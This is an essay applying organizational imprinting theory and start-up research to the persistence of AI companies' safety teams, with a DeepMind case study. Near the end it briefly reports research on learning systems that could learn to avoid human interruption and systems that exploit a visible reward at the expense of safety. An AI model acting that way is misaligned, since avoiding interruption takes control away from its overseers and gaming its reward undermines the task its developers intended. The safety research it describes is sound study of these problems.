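# How the founding conditions of AI safety teams persist

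## What imprinting is and what it predicts for a safety team

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually have one or more safety teams, whose main task is to study or reduce harm from the company's own models. Some members test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack or biological weapon. Others work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Still others write the company's safety framework, the rules for which safeguards a model needs if it has dangerous capabilities. Responsible AI teams, which deal with the fairness, ethics and social harms of AI products, are often in another part of the company and can often only advise.

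DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has kept a technical safety team for many years. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it the following May. The two teams had similar tasks, and many things could explain why only one lasted, including a chief executive's priorities and pressure from competitors. Another possible explanation is that the companies set up their teams differently and later managers found those first arrangements hard to undo. Sociologists call this general process imprinting, in which an organization, unit or person takes on features of its surroundings in a short formative period and keeps them after those surroundings change.

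### From building trades to a definition

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe put the idea forward in 1965, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Organizations*. He had noticed that organizations founded in one era keep the features of that era. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), a reprinted statement of the argument, uses the urban construction industry as its example. Specialized craftsmen, specialized subcontractors, craft unions and a contract between builder and customer all took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution, and they persisted. This form of organization needed dense settlement, enforceable contracts, wage laborers free to move between employers, and guild-like bodies that trained people outside the family. It could not arise in agrarian societies because they mostly lacked these things.

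Stinchcombe gave two reasons why the craft form has lasted in building. It suits the problems of the work, and tradition and vested interest protect it. If a safety team keeps its original design because the design works, a sensible manager starting afresh would choose the same design today, and the team's history adds little to the explanation. History matters most where the original design is no longer the obvious choice but survives anyway.

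The same chapter introduced the "liability of newness". As Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations* summarizes it, new kinds of organization are prone to fail until people work out how the new structures are meant to function. This is a rival explanation for the opening contrast, since a ten-month-old team may close because it is new, whatever its founders did.

Stinchcombe wrote about whole types of organization. Later researchers applied the claim to single firms and even to single posts, and began to use the word "imprinting" more loosely. A 2013 review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave it a more precise, three-part definition, which Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) quote in full in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*. First, the organization goes through a sensitive period, a short phase when it is unusually open to influence. Second, during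 that phase it takes on characteristics that reflect its environment. Third, those characteristics persist "despite significant environmental changes in subsequent periods".

For a safety team, the sensitive period is roughly its first year, when the head is still hiring, nobody has settled what the team may decide, and colleagues elsewhere are forming a view of what the team is for. The third part of the definition is the hardest to meet. If a team keeps its first mandate while its company keeps the same leaders, strategy and rivals, that is not evidence of imprinting, because nothing has pressed the team to change it.

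Founding is only one sensitive period. A merger or a change of chief executive can open another, in which new lasting features may form over or beside the old ones. This is called reimprinting. Favero and colleagues list four things that can happen to an original imprint: it can persist, grow stronger, decay, or change into something else as newer imprints mix with it. This is realistic, but it makes the theory too flexible, because imprinting can explain why a team kept its old features and reimprinting can explain why it changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying the later sensitive period from an event outside the team, such as a merger, before looking at whether the team's features changed.

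Favero and colleagues also complain that much of the literature assumes imprinting without demonstrating it. A historian who knows how a team ended can always find something at its beginning that seems to foreshadow the end. To guard against this, the historian should decide in advance which founding features count and apply the same list to teams that lasted and teams that did not.

### Inertia, path dependence and selection

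Old arrangements can also survive for reasons that have little to do with imprinting.

Inertia is the most general of these. Population ecologists, who study organizations somewhat as biologists study species, argue that organizations need stable routines to be reliable and accountable, and that these routines then make them slow to adapt. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, say that all organizations stiffen in this way, especially as they age and grow. Inertia therefore predicts that an established safety team will resist reorganization, but not which of its features will be hardest to change. Imprinting predicts that features from the founding period will be harder to change than features the team picked up later, say in its fourth year. If both are equally hard to change, inertia is enough to explain the resistance.

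Path dependence is easy to confuse with imprinting, and many researchers use the terms interchangeably. Sydow and colleagues found more than eighty papers in three leading journals between 1995 and 2008 that referred to path dependence, and judged that the term was usually used more as a metaphor than as a theory. Their own version has three phases. At first the choice is fairly open. Then some event sets off self-reinforcing feedback, in which each repetition of a choice makes the next more attractive. Finally the alternatives become impractical, even better ones. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which has dominated for more than a century although more efficient layouts exist.

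An imprinted pattern is already formed at the founding and then persists, whereas a path-dependent one takes shape later, in a way nobody could have predicted at the start. Suppose a safety team specializes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. If its founding announcement gave it that job and it still does that job ten years later under other leaders, this looks like an imprint. If the team instead began with four lines of research, had an early success with interpretability, attracted applicants who liked that success, and ended up with nobody able to do anything else, that is path dependence, and nobody could have foreseen it from the founding documents. Sydow and colleagues allow that the two can combine, since an imprint may narrow the options open in the first phase of a path.

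Selection acts on the whole population of teams, and it can make founding mandates look more persistent than they are. Suppose ten companies each found a safety team to do long-term research. Six of the teams later switch to reviewing products, and cost-cutting then closes all six. Someone who surveys the field afterwards finds four teams, all with their original mandates, and concludes that original mandates nearly always persist, when only four in ten did. Because this error comes from looking only at survivors, the dissolved teams matter at least as much to this subject as the durable ones.

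### What a company fixes when it creates a team

Five founding conditions are specific enough to look for in announcements, staff lists, company documents and the accounts of former employees.

| Founding condition | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Mandate | What the company tells the team to do, and what the team may decide as opposed to advise on |
| First hires | The first head and the early members, with their training and professional ties |
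| Norms | Early working habits, such as what the team publishes and how its members voice disagreement |
| Resources | Staff positions, money, computing power and access to the company's models |
| Reporting line | Whom the head answers to, and how far that person is from the people who decide on releases |

The conditions depend on one another. A mandate to test every model is of little use without access to the models, and a short reporting line is most useful when it leads to an executive sponsor, a senior leader who protects the team's budget, access and standing. Sponsorship is hard to classify because it can be both a founding condition and a current one. It may exist on the first day, but it lasts only as long as the sponsor has power and stays interested.

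A safety team can be effective in one respect and ineffective in another, so it helps to separate four outcomes: whether the unit survives, how its resources compare with what the company promised, whether its work continues there or elsewhere, and whether it influences training and release decisions. A company can dissolve a team but move its projects intact to another department. It can also keep a team for a decade and never let it delay a product. Influence matters most for safety but is the hardest to see from outside, since companies seldom publish the advice they turned down.

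An imprint is not necessarily good. A team that starts with only the power to advise may remain in that weak position for years because of its imprint.

A safety team's trait may date from the founding of the company rather than the founding of the team, since the company makes up most of the team's surroundings. If a safety team publishes freely, its first head may have started the practice, or every research group in the company may have published freely since the company began. Comparing groups inside the company helps to separate the two explanations. A trait that the safety team shares with the groups working on products probably comes from the company. A trait is more likely to be an imprint on the team if those groups lack it, or if it differs between two safety teams that the company founded at different times.

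The distinction also limits how far research on start-ups applies to safety teams. A young firm can survive losing some of the customers, investors and lenders it depends on, but a safety team depends on its parent company for nearly everything, and one executive decision can end it. Current leadership should therefore influence a safety team more than it does a start-up, and founding conditions should influence it less.

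### Four predictions

If imprinting does operate on safety teams, four things should show up in their histories.

1. Features of the first mandate survive changes of staff. Founders need not stay for their arrangements to last. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) observed a social venture whose entrepreneurs left soon after founding it, and traced how the remaining members carried the initial imprint forward and altered it. Among American start-ups generally, *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* reports that firms tend to become less likely to change once a founder has gone, perhaps because founders are unusually able to bring together the resources that change requires. That result is a correlation, but it goes against the intuition that a founder's exit frees a firm to start again. For a safety team, the prediction fails if each new head or new chief executive rewrites the mandate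 without much difficulty, or if the mandate shifts whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

2. The first head and the first hires shape what their successors can do. Part of this is the position imprint, the lasting effect of a post's first holder on what people expect of later holders. Part of it is know-how that leaves with the people who have it. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, used premature deaths to measure the second part, since a death removes an employee for reasons that usually have nothing to do with how the firm is doing. Losing someone who had joined in a start-up's first year reduced employment and revenue for at least ten years, while losing a later joiner did slight and temporary harm. Safety researchers mostly resign, and often because the team is already in trouble, so their departures are a symptom as much as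 a cause. It would count against the prediction if a successor with a different background and a stronger sponsor quickly gained powers that the first head never had, or if a team replaced its early members and carried on as before.

3. Overturning the founding arrangements brings departures and loss of function. People join a team on an understanding of what it is for, and some leave when that changes, as Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, found in young technology firms whose leaders changed the original model of employment. The loss of a founder can have a similar effect. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, which also relies on premature deaths, finds that employee turnover rises after a founder's departure, and rises more in older and larger start-ups, where one might have expected the founder to matter less. Timing decides whether a safety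 team's history fits. Departures that come before the reorganization cannot be its result. Nor does the prediction gain anything if researchers leave at the same rate from groups whose arrangements nobody touched, because a rival's pay offers would explain that just as well. A company that moved a team under a new executive, narrowed its mandate and kept both its people and its output would be a clear counterexample.

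4. Methods and written rules outlast organizational units. A testing procedure or a safety framework can pass to another department in a way that a team's standing cannot. Once several departments follow the same rule, each can anticipate what the others will do, and dropping the rule becomes costly for all of them. Sydow and colleagues call this a coordination effect and count it among the causes of path dependence, so a rule may start as an imprint and last for another reason. The prediction fails if a company abandons a team's rules soon after dissolving the team, or loosens them each time competition sharpens. There is a less obvious failure too. Some safety methods also make a model more useful to customers, and a company would keep those whoever had invented them. A rule that costs the company something and survives its authors is much stronger evidence.

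The most serious challenge to all four is that a team's fortunes may depend only on who leads the company now and how much pressure its rivals are putting on it. *Founding conditions and the survival of new firms* (Geroski, Mata and Portugal, 2010) tested a similar alternative on ordinary firms. It estimated the effects of founding and current conditions together, in a model that allowed the founding effects to fade. In most cases, the founding effects lasted for several years with little weakening. The paper's 2003 version, which drew on 118,114 new Portuguese firms observed between 1983 and 1993, found that founding conditions sometimes mattered more than current ones.

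Only a handful of safety teams have histories to study, so the same comparison between founding and current conditions has to rest on timing and contrast. If teams with different origins, at different companies, gain and lose influence together whenever competition intensifies, current conditions explain most of the change. If two teams under the same chief executive in the same year had different origins and different fates, that would suggest founding conditions matter more, provided that the executive did not value one team's subject more.

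## What studies of young firms found about founders, first post-holders and change

Much of the best evidence on founding choices comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley that began in 1994. Two Stanford professors, James Baron and Michael Hannan, set it up, and Diane Burton worked with them. Most earlier research on how companies manage employees had looked at mature firms. The Stanford group wanted to study firms while the people who designed them could still explain what they had been trying to build.

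*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) covers the first 100 firms. The researchers chose firms with at least ten employees, because they assumed that smaller ones hardly need formal personnel systems. They also tried to limit the sample to firms no more than ten years old, because memories of a founding fade. Commercial databases listed 676 such firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. The researchers approached 250, and 100 agreed to take part. Later recruitment brought the total to 173, though most analyses use fewer because some firms gave incomplete answers.

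Graduate students interviewed each company's founder for about an hour, its current chief executive for 45 minutes, and the manager responsible for personnel for an hour and a half. They also collected business plans, organization charts and personnel manuals. Their main question to founders was whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind". About two-thirds could describe one, and almost half had a very clear one. Some had copied a university, some a Japanese company, and some Hewlett-Packard, an electronics firm that many people in Silicon Valley admired. Others rejected the whole idea. One founder told the interviewers that "models are a source of failure for start-ups" and argued that a company should succeed first and work out its model afterwards.

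### Three dimensions and five blueprints

In this research, a blueprint is a founder's model of how to hire people, attach them to the firm and coordinate their work. The researchers arrived at three dimensions by reading the transcripts for points on which founders differed, rather than starting with a list of blueprints.

Attachment is what keeps employees at the firm. Some founders relied on an emotional bond, which the researchers called "love". One such founder remembered that Bill Hewlett, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, still cooked hamburgers for the staff at the company picnic. Other founders expected people to stay for difficult and interesting work, and to be more loyal to a project than to the company. A few thought pay was enough.

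Selection is the basis on which a founder chooses whom to hire. A founder might look for someone with the skills to do a particular job immediately, someone with long-term potential, or someone who would fit in with the others.

Coordination covers how the firm controls work. Founders most often left this control to colleagues and the company's culture. Those who hired scientists often trusted the scientists' professional training and gave them a lot of independence. Others preferred written procedures, and some planned to oversee everyone themselves.

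In the 1996 paper, each of the three dimensions had three options, which gives 27 possible combinations. Of the firms that the researchers could classify on all three, 71% fell into just three combinations, which Baron and colleagues named the star, engineering and commitment models. They named a rarer fourth the factory. The group later treated direct oversight as a separate form of coordination, which raised the number of possible combinations to 36, and replaced the factory with two models, bureaucracy and autocracy. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, gives the shares for the 154 firms with enough information.

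| Model | Attachment | Selection | Coordination | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Emotional bond | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 3.9% |

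These five models account for 57% of the firms. Nearly all the others matched at least one of the models on all but one dimension.

The figure for the engineering model is probably too high. Many founders named more than one option and would not say which mattered most. In *Labor Pains*, Baron and colleagues coded such answers as challenging work, skills and control by colleagues, which together make up the engineering model. A founder with no firm views could therefore end up in the largest group.

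The options cluster for good reasons. A firm that trains its employees heavily gains more from keeping them, so it also gains more from hiring carefully. New employees learn what a firm expects of them faster when its pay, hiring and supervision are consistent with one another. The same reasons make it hard to change one element alone. For example, if a firm hired people for cultural fit and trusted them to supervise one another, introducing close monitoring undermines the reason many of them joined.

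Founders' choice of model also varied with the type of work. In medical technology and research, 42.3% of founders used the star model, compared with 1.6% in the other industries. These founders recruited scientists and borrowed the habits of academic science. An AI company that hires researchers from universities would probably also start close to the star model, whatever its founders thought about safety.

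### What the first blueprint predicted

Baron and colleagues found in 1996 that a founder's blueprint shaped which personnel policies a firm adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed its first full-time personnel manager. This is weak evidence of imprinting, since founders who are still in charge may just be carrying out their plans.

A later analysis of administrative overhead is more persuasive. The founder's original blueprint predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had when the researchers visited, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. Something about the original design was still affecting the firm after its leaders had changed their minds or left. The result also makes it less likely that people had adjusted their stories to match the current firm, because the current chief executive's answers should then have been the better predictor.

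MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*, which covers 167 of the firms, reports that those with the commitment model were the most likely to reach a stock-market listing. Many people would have expected the star or engineering model to do best in an industry so short of technical talent. However, a few unusual successes could have had a large effect on the result, because only about a dozen of the firms (7%) had started with the commitment model.

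Rigoglioso (2007), writing for Stanford's business school about the project's last major study, reports that firms with the bureaucratic and autocratic models failed most often and grew most slowly in market value. The star and commitment models helped start-ups succeed.

### Changing the blueprint or replacing the chief executive

That last study, which Hannan and Baron published with Greta Hsu and Özgecan Koçak in October 2006, covered more than 150 firms. It compared the effects of changing the founder's blueprint with those of replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider. Firms that changed the blueprint were three times as likely to fail as firms that kept it, and their long-term stock valuations were nearly six times lower. Replacing the chief executive slowed stock price growth for a while but did not significantly raise the failure rate.

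The researchers think a new blueprint unsettles employees more than a new boss does because employees see the blueprint as part of what the firm is. If this also holds for safety teams, they should cope better with a new head than with a new understanding of what the team is for. Outside observers might easily assume the opposite, because newspapers cover the departure of a well-known researcher but seldom notice a change in how the team hires or who checks its work.

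A new chief executive often brings a new blueprint, so Baron and colleagues had to use statistics to separate the effects of the two changes. In *Labor Pains*, they report that 64.3% of firms with a founder still in charge had kept all three dimensions of the blueprint, compared with 23.6% of firms whose chief executive was not a founder. Some of that gap may come from the method, since a founder who was still chief executive would often have been describing both the original blueprint and the current one.

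The tripled failure rate is best taken as an upper estimate of the damage done by the change itself. Hannan told Rigoglioso that firms often changed how they managed people in order to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors when money was short. A firm that is running out of money is already more likely to fail, so the shortage probably caused some of the extra failures. The same problem arises in judging the effect of reorganizing a safety team that has already lost its influence.

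*Labor Pains* looks more closely at how changing a firm's blueprint does harm, using annual staff turnover from 1991 to 1995 at 101 firms. Turnover rose after a change of blueprint, and Baron and colleagues considered two explanations. Long-serving employees might leave because the firm had broken the understanding on which they joined. Or the firm's reputation might lag behind the change, attracting recruits who wanted the old model and soon left in disappointment. The departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, which favors the first explanation. Higher turnover in turn slowed revenue growth.

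The researchers could not tell exactly when each firm had changed its blueprint, so some firms might have changed it because they were already losing people and wanted to stop it. They had evidence against this, but called their findings suggestive, not definitive. For a safety team, it matters who leaves as well as when. If a company narrows the team's mandate and most of those who leave joined at the start, the pattern resembles the one in Silicon Valley. If most are recent recruits, poor hiring or better offers elsewhere are more likely causes.

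Keeping the first blueprint forever is not a solution either. Hannan said that the bureaucratic and autocratic models work better once a company is large, but that switching to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. Safety teams may well face a similar problem. Half a dozen researchers can agree on what to test, whereas a company that releases models every few months needs written procedures and fixed deadlines. Introducing these may be necessary and may still drive away the people who built the team.

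### The first holder of a post

Burton and Christine Beckman applied the idea of imprinting to individual jobs. They asked whether the first person to hold a position in a young firm, such as its head of marketing, affects how long later holders stay. People in a given job usually have similar professional backgrounds, but some first holders have an unusual one, as when a firm gives its first marketing job to an engineer.

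When the first holder had an unusual background, every later holder was more likely to leave. The successors who stayed longest had the background the profession expects and also resembled the first holder. Surprisingly, resembling the first holder mattered more to how long successors stayed than having the expected background. In the marketing example, another engineer would tend to last longer than a conventional marketer.

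A plausible mechanism is that the first person in a post divides up the work to suit their abilities, and colleagues come to treat that division as the job. For example, an engineer in charge of marketing might write the technical documents and leave advertising to someone else. A conventional marketer who later took over would find that the job included unfamiliar technical writing and lacked much of the work they expected, such as advertising.

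This finding comes closest to a safety team's situation because it concerns a single post inside a larger organization. Suppose an AI company's first head of safety is a machine-learning researcher who publishes papers and has little to do with product launches. If the company later replaces the researcher with someone from aviation safety who expects to sign off on releases, colleagues may see the request as a grab for power, although it would be routine in aviation. The successor may leave within a year, and outsiders would blame the individual, although much of the trouble dates from the first appointment.

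However, the study measured how long people stayed, and a head of safety can stay for years without influencing anything. It also leaves open whether a determined chief executive could reset expectations by publicly backing the newcomer.

In *Founding the Future*, Beckman and Burton also studied whole management teams, following firms from their founding to their stock-market listing. They found support for path dependence, the view that the starting team limits what comes later. On the competing life-cycle view, a firm adds the managers it needs as it grows, so firms of similar size end up with similar teams wherever they began. The founders' earlier experience and the functions that existed at the start predicted both the backgrounds of later top managers and the firm's later structure. Founding teams with narrow experience had trouble adding functions they lacked.

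People who have never worked with a good lawyer or salesperson have trouble recognizing one and know few they could call. A safety team made up entirely of machine-learning researchers might lack experience in policy, security or auditing other people's work, and it may notice the gap only when it has to persuade an executive to delay a product.

### What goes when founders and early employees go

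An imprint should survive the loss of the people who created it if it lies mainly in the firm's routines, but not if it lies mainly in those people. The studies of premature deaths in American start-ups give some support to both explanations.

Choi and colleagues examined roughly 25,000 start-ups in which a member of the first-year team had died, and matched each to a similar firm without such a death. They counted as founders the three best-paid people present from the first day or, if one person owned the business, the owner and the two best-paid employees. They called everyone else on the first year's payroll an "early joiner". After an early joiner died, employment and revenue each stayed about 6% lower, whereas firms that lost someone hired in the second year recovered within two or three years.

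Choi and colleagues attribute the surprisingly large effect of one year to what economists call organization capital, the norms, routines and unwritten knowledge that make a firm different from its competitors. The first team creates this capital, and much of it stays in its members' heads. Consistent with this, early joiners mattered more, relative to founders, where the initial team was small and each person held a larger share of what the team knew. Most safety teams start small. Still, a 6% loss is modest. A start-up that loses an early employee is usually somewhat smaller than it would have been, but it is still recognizably the same business.

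Losing a founder sharply reduced a firm's chance of survival, mostly within the first year, whereas losing an early joiner mainly left the firm smaller. Employees also leave when founders do, and *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* reports that the effect is strongest among those who had worked with the founder longest and those of the same sex as the founder. This suggests that personal ties account for part of the attachment that the Stanford researchers described. If a safety team's first head resigned, others could therefore follow even if the company left the team's mandate unchanged.

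The finding that start-ups change less after losing a founder is also based on premature deaths, which supports a causal reading. In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, J. Daniel Kim and Minjae Kim counted a start-up as having changed if it moved to a new location or industry. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, a summary of the study from Minjae Kim's former university, says that across 33,000 start-ups, losing a founder made such a change about 24% less likely, and that the effect could double in a recession. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* gives a figure of about 50% and says the effect is especially strong in a recession. The 50% figure may simply be the one for recessions.

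This seems to contradict *Labor Pains*, in which firms run by someone other than a founder had changed their blueprints far more often. The two results can both be true, because a founder's death leaves a firm with no planned succession and without the person best able to gather money and staff for a new direction, while a board that replaces a founder has often chosen the successor to change things. The two results also concern different outcomes, since a firm can overhaul how it manages people without leaving its industry.

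What happens after a founder leaves therefore depends largely on how they leave and what kind of founder they were. In *Survival beyond succession*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) studied early American magazines, many of them started to promote a cause, and found that the effect of a founder's departure on a magazine's chance of failing depended strongly on the founder's ideological zeal. Safety teams also attract founders with strong convictions, so averages from ordinary software companies may be a poor guide to what happens when those founders leave.

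The economists Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg found in 2009 that young companies' lines of business stayed stable while their managers changed. This is the best-known evidence against treating founders as central, and it suggests that the initial idea lasts and the people are replaceable. It fits the Kims' finding that firms seldom switch industry after a founder dies. It is harder to reconcile with the lasting harm of losing an early joiner, though both can be true, because a company can stay in the same business for a decade and do it slightly worse.

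A safety team's subject is the equivalent of a firm's line of business. A team that began by testing models for dangerous abilities may still be doing so ten years later with none of its original staff. That would be a weak kind of persistence, because the new staff could be worse at finding problems, or people could have stopped acting on what the team found.

### How later events change an imprint

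Most of the Silicon Valley firms whose founders had given up the top job had changed at least one dimension of the original blueprint, often within ten years of founding. Yet the original blueprint still predicted a firm's administrative overhead, while the current one did not. An imprint can therefore remain in a firm's structure after it has faded from what leaders say they believe. A new chief executive can quickly announce a new approach, while the managers, job descriptions and reporting rules that developed under the old one stay in place.

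De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips observed the social venture whose entrepreneurs left early, and in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* they call this kind of layering sedimentation. As in geology, new material settles on top of old without removing it. Sedimentation differs from both replacement, in which the new arrangement wipes out the old one, and simple persistence.

A safety team might start as a research group and later be given the job of reviewing every product before launch. If the company replaces the researchers with reviewers, changes how it judges their work and stops publishing research, the new mandate has replaced the old one. If the same people do the reviews but still earn promotion through their papers, the new mandate has only been added to the old one. The organization chart would look the same in both cases, but the second team might write excellent reviews of the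 questions its members find interesting and hurried reviews of everything else.

The Stanford data also suggest which events might open a new sensitive period. Baron and colleagues accounted separately for venture capital funding and stock-market listings in their study of turnover, because both bring in money and commonly change a firm's leadership and routines at the same time. Rapid growth could also open a sensitive period, since it strains an organization and a firm that hires in a hurry makes more mistakes. AI companies have gone through all of these events, sometimes within a few years, so their safety teams have had more opportunities for reimprinting than most departments of an ordinary firm.

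How long the first leader stays should matter too. In a prediction about turnover, Baron and colleagues argued that founders who stay longer have more time to build their model into the firm and to part with employees who do not suit it, so the model can outlast them. If they are right, a safety team whose first head leaves after ten months should have a shallower imprint, and should be easier for a new executive to reshape, than one whose first head stays for five years.

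Founders also bring imprints from earlier employers. The founder who remembered the hamburgers had learned from Hewlett-Packard to treat a company as a family, and wanted to keep as much of that as possible while the new firm grew. Burton points out that the influence can also work in reverse, since people who were unhappy with how others run companies may choose a different model for their own. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could have been influenced in either way. Shared practices do not prove inheritance, because both companies also recruit from the same universities. A practice that the founders adopted in open disagreement with OpenAI would be stronger evidence of its influence.

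### How far the findings apply to safety teams

The Stanford researchers excluded the operating units of other organizations from their sample because they feared that the structure of such units would reflect wider influences they could not adequately control for. A safety team inside a large AI company is one of these units. The firms they studied had founders who could decide whom to hire, how to pay them and how to supervise them, whereas the head of a safety team usually starts with the company's pay scales, interview process and performance reviews.

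Baron and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that a team can have its own blueprint. They argue that an organization is under pressure to treat its employees alike, because different rules for different departments cause resentment. The pressure is greatest where departments depend on one another technically, staff have similar backgrounds and often move between departments, and the company has a strong culture. Much of this applies to a safety team that works beside the researchers who build the models. Its members may have the same degrees as those researchers, use the same computers and sometimes move to their teams. The safety team's blueprint is then likely to be the company's, and the team has little say when the company changes it.

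The sample is also narrow. All the firms were based in Silicon Valley and started between 1982 and 1994. The typical firm was about six years old, and well over half of the first hundred had fewer than 250 employees. Firms that failed early never entered the study, so the worst founding choices may be missing from it. Baron and colleagues say they do not claim the five models hold outside this group. An AI developer in 2026 may employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on computing, and a safety team's access to that computing has no obvious counterpart in a software start-up of 1990.

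Another difficulty is that the outcomes studied are nearly all commercial. A start-up fails when it runs out of money, but an executive can close a safety team even in a year of record revenue. A safety team also has no equivalent of a stock-market listing, and a founding blueprint that helps a company reach one could make a safety team worse. The commitment model, which did best in Silicon Valley, selects people for how well they fit in. Such people may find it harder to tell colleagues that their product is not ready, which a safety team sometimes has to do. Nobody has tested this on safety teams, but it is reason enough not to rank founding blueprints for them by business performance.

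The findings on single posts and small first teams should transfer to AI safety teams better than those on whole blueprints. A post can exist in a company of any size, and colleagues form expectations about it in much the same way. Unwritten knowledge is also hard to replace in any small group. But even these studies followed firms with no parent company.

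## DeepMind: oversight boards and a technical safety team

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders negotiated for an outside board to oversee its most powerful systems, but no such board ever worked. Around 2016, DeepMind also began to build a technical team to study how advanced AI could go wrong, and that team still exists. A separate responsibility team tests models for dangerous abilities and studies their effects on users. In September 2026, Google moved that team out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying. The board, the technical team and the responsibility team all answered to the same founders and owner, which makes it easier to see how else they differed.

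### Why no oversight board lasted

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. Hassabis and Legg were already interested in the dangers of AGI. They met at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarizes an interview with Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that AI was the biggest risk of the century, with an engineered disease a close second.

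The founders made safety a formal condition of the sale to Google. Google agreed that DeepMind's technology would not be used for weapons and that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. The founders probably had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google needed their consent to buy the company, because afterward they could only argue or threaten to resign.

The committee, usually called the ethics board, met in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. The meeting failed, and the board never became a working body. In December of that year Musk and others announced OpenAI, a direct competitor. DeepMind could hardly keep showing its plans to somebody who was backing a rival, so the choice of participants was a weakness from the start. Another weakness was the board's task of overseeing the deployment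 of AGI, which did not yet exist, so it had no regular decisions to make. The board also relied on Google for meetings and information, so Google could block it by no longer providing them, without openly breaking the agreement.

Hassabis and the other founders then tried to change who controlled DeepMind. Mallaby described these talks, known inside the company as Project Mario, in the magazine *Colossus* in March 2026. The planned board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015), and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed two independents to outvote the other, so much would have depended on who chose the independents.

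Alphabet could stop this plan by declining to sign it. It owned DeepMind and paid for its research, and under the plan it would have given up the final say over both. The founders could have left and started again, but they would have needed money and computing power on a scale that few other companies could offer. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind managers had told staff that the lab's long effort to win more independence from Google was over.

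The ethics board never became part of routine work, so its failure to last is weaker evidence against imprinting than it first appears. Both sides had agreed to the board, and the 2014 sale was the kind of transition in which lasting features are supposed to form. But in the Silicon Valley firms, the founders' first designs lasted in routine practices, such as how many managers a firm employed. No one's job depended on the ethics board, and other departments had not learned to follow any procedure connected with it, so later managers had nothing to undo.

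The weapons condition lasted longer. Google made a broader public pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the language in February 2025. In April 2026, Google signed a deal that lets the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Hassabis was still DeepMind's chief executive on both dates, so the loss of a founder cannot explain the change. Mallaby accepts that Hassabis has not held to the military commitment. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. TBPN Digest connects this with a race that no company can easily slow down alone.

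### A research team close to a founder

The technical team required much less from Google. Its early members included Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Pedro Ortega, all researchers in machine learning or the theory behind it. Some had close professional ties to Legg. Leike and Tom Everitt, another early contributor, had written their doctoral theses under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence who had also supervised Legg's. A team recruited this way was likely to treat safety as a set of research problems about very capable future systems, rather than start by asking who should approve a product.

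The first papers fit that description. In 2016 Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, studied what happens when people repeatedly interrupt an AI system that learns by trial and error. If interruptions reduce the reward it collects, the system may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, does not learn to avoid interruptions, and showed how to adjust another method so that it doesn't either.

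A year later the team published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In each, the system receives a reward for doing its task, while the researchers keep a hidden score for doing it safely. For instance, a system might get its reward faster by pushing a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. The team tested two leading learning methods of the time, and neither could solve the worlds satisfactorily. Both did what the visible reward encouraged, but that reward left out things the researchers cared about.

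In 2018 Leike, Legg and others proposed a general approach called reward modeling. People compare or rate examples of what a system does, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first system trains on those predictions. For tasks too hard for people to judge alone, systems trained earlier would help them. The proposal built on a 2017 paper about learning from human preferences by researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI.

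Legg co-wrote the gridworlds and reward modeling papers, so the team had a founder's personal support from its early years, well before anyone publicly described him as its executive sponsor. Most of what the team needed was jobs, computers and permission to publish, which DeepMind's own leaders could provide without anyone at Alphabet giving up any control.

Leike left for OpenAI in 2021. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described the team's recent work in October 2024. By then the team's leaders were Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, none of whom had been in the first group, and Legg was the executive sponsor. The team called itself the main one at the company working on technical approaches to existential risk, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

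The team was also growing quickly, by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing, so it almost doubled in less than two years. Estimates of its size run from 30 to 50 people. If they refer to late 2024, the team had only about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, seven years after it began. For most of its history, it was small for a team at a large AI laboratory. Its recent growth probably owes more to the success of ChatGPT and the public attention that followed than to how the team was founded, since it had not grown this way before.

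### Which lines of research continued

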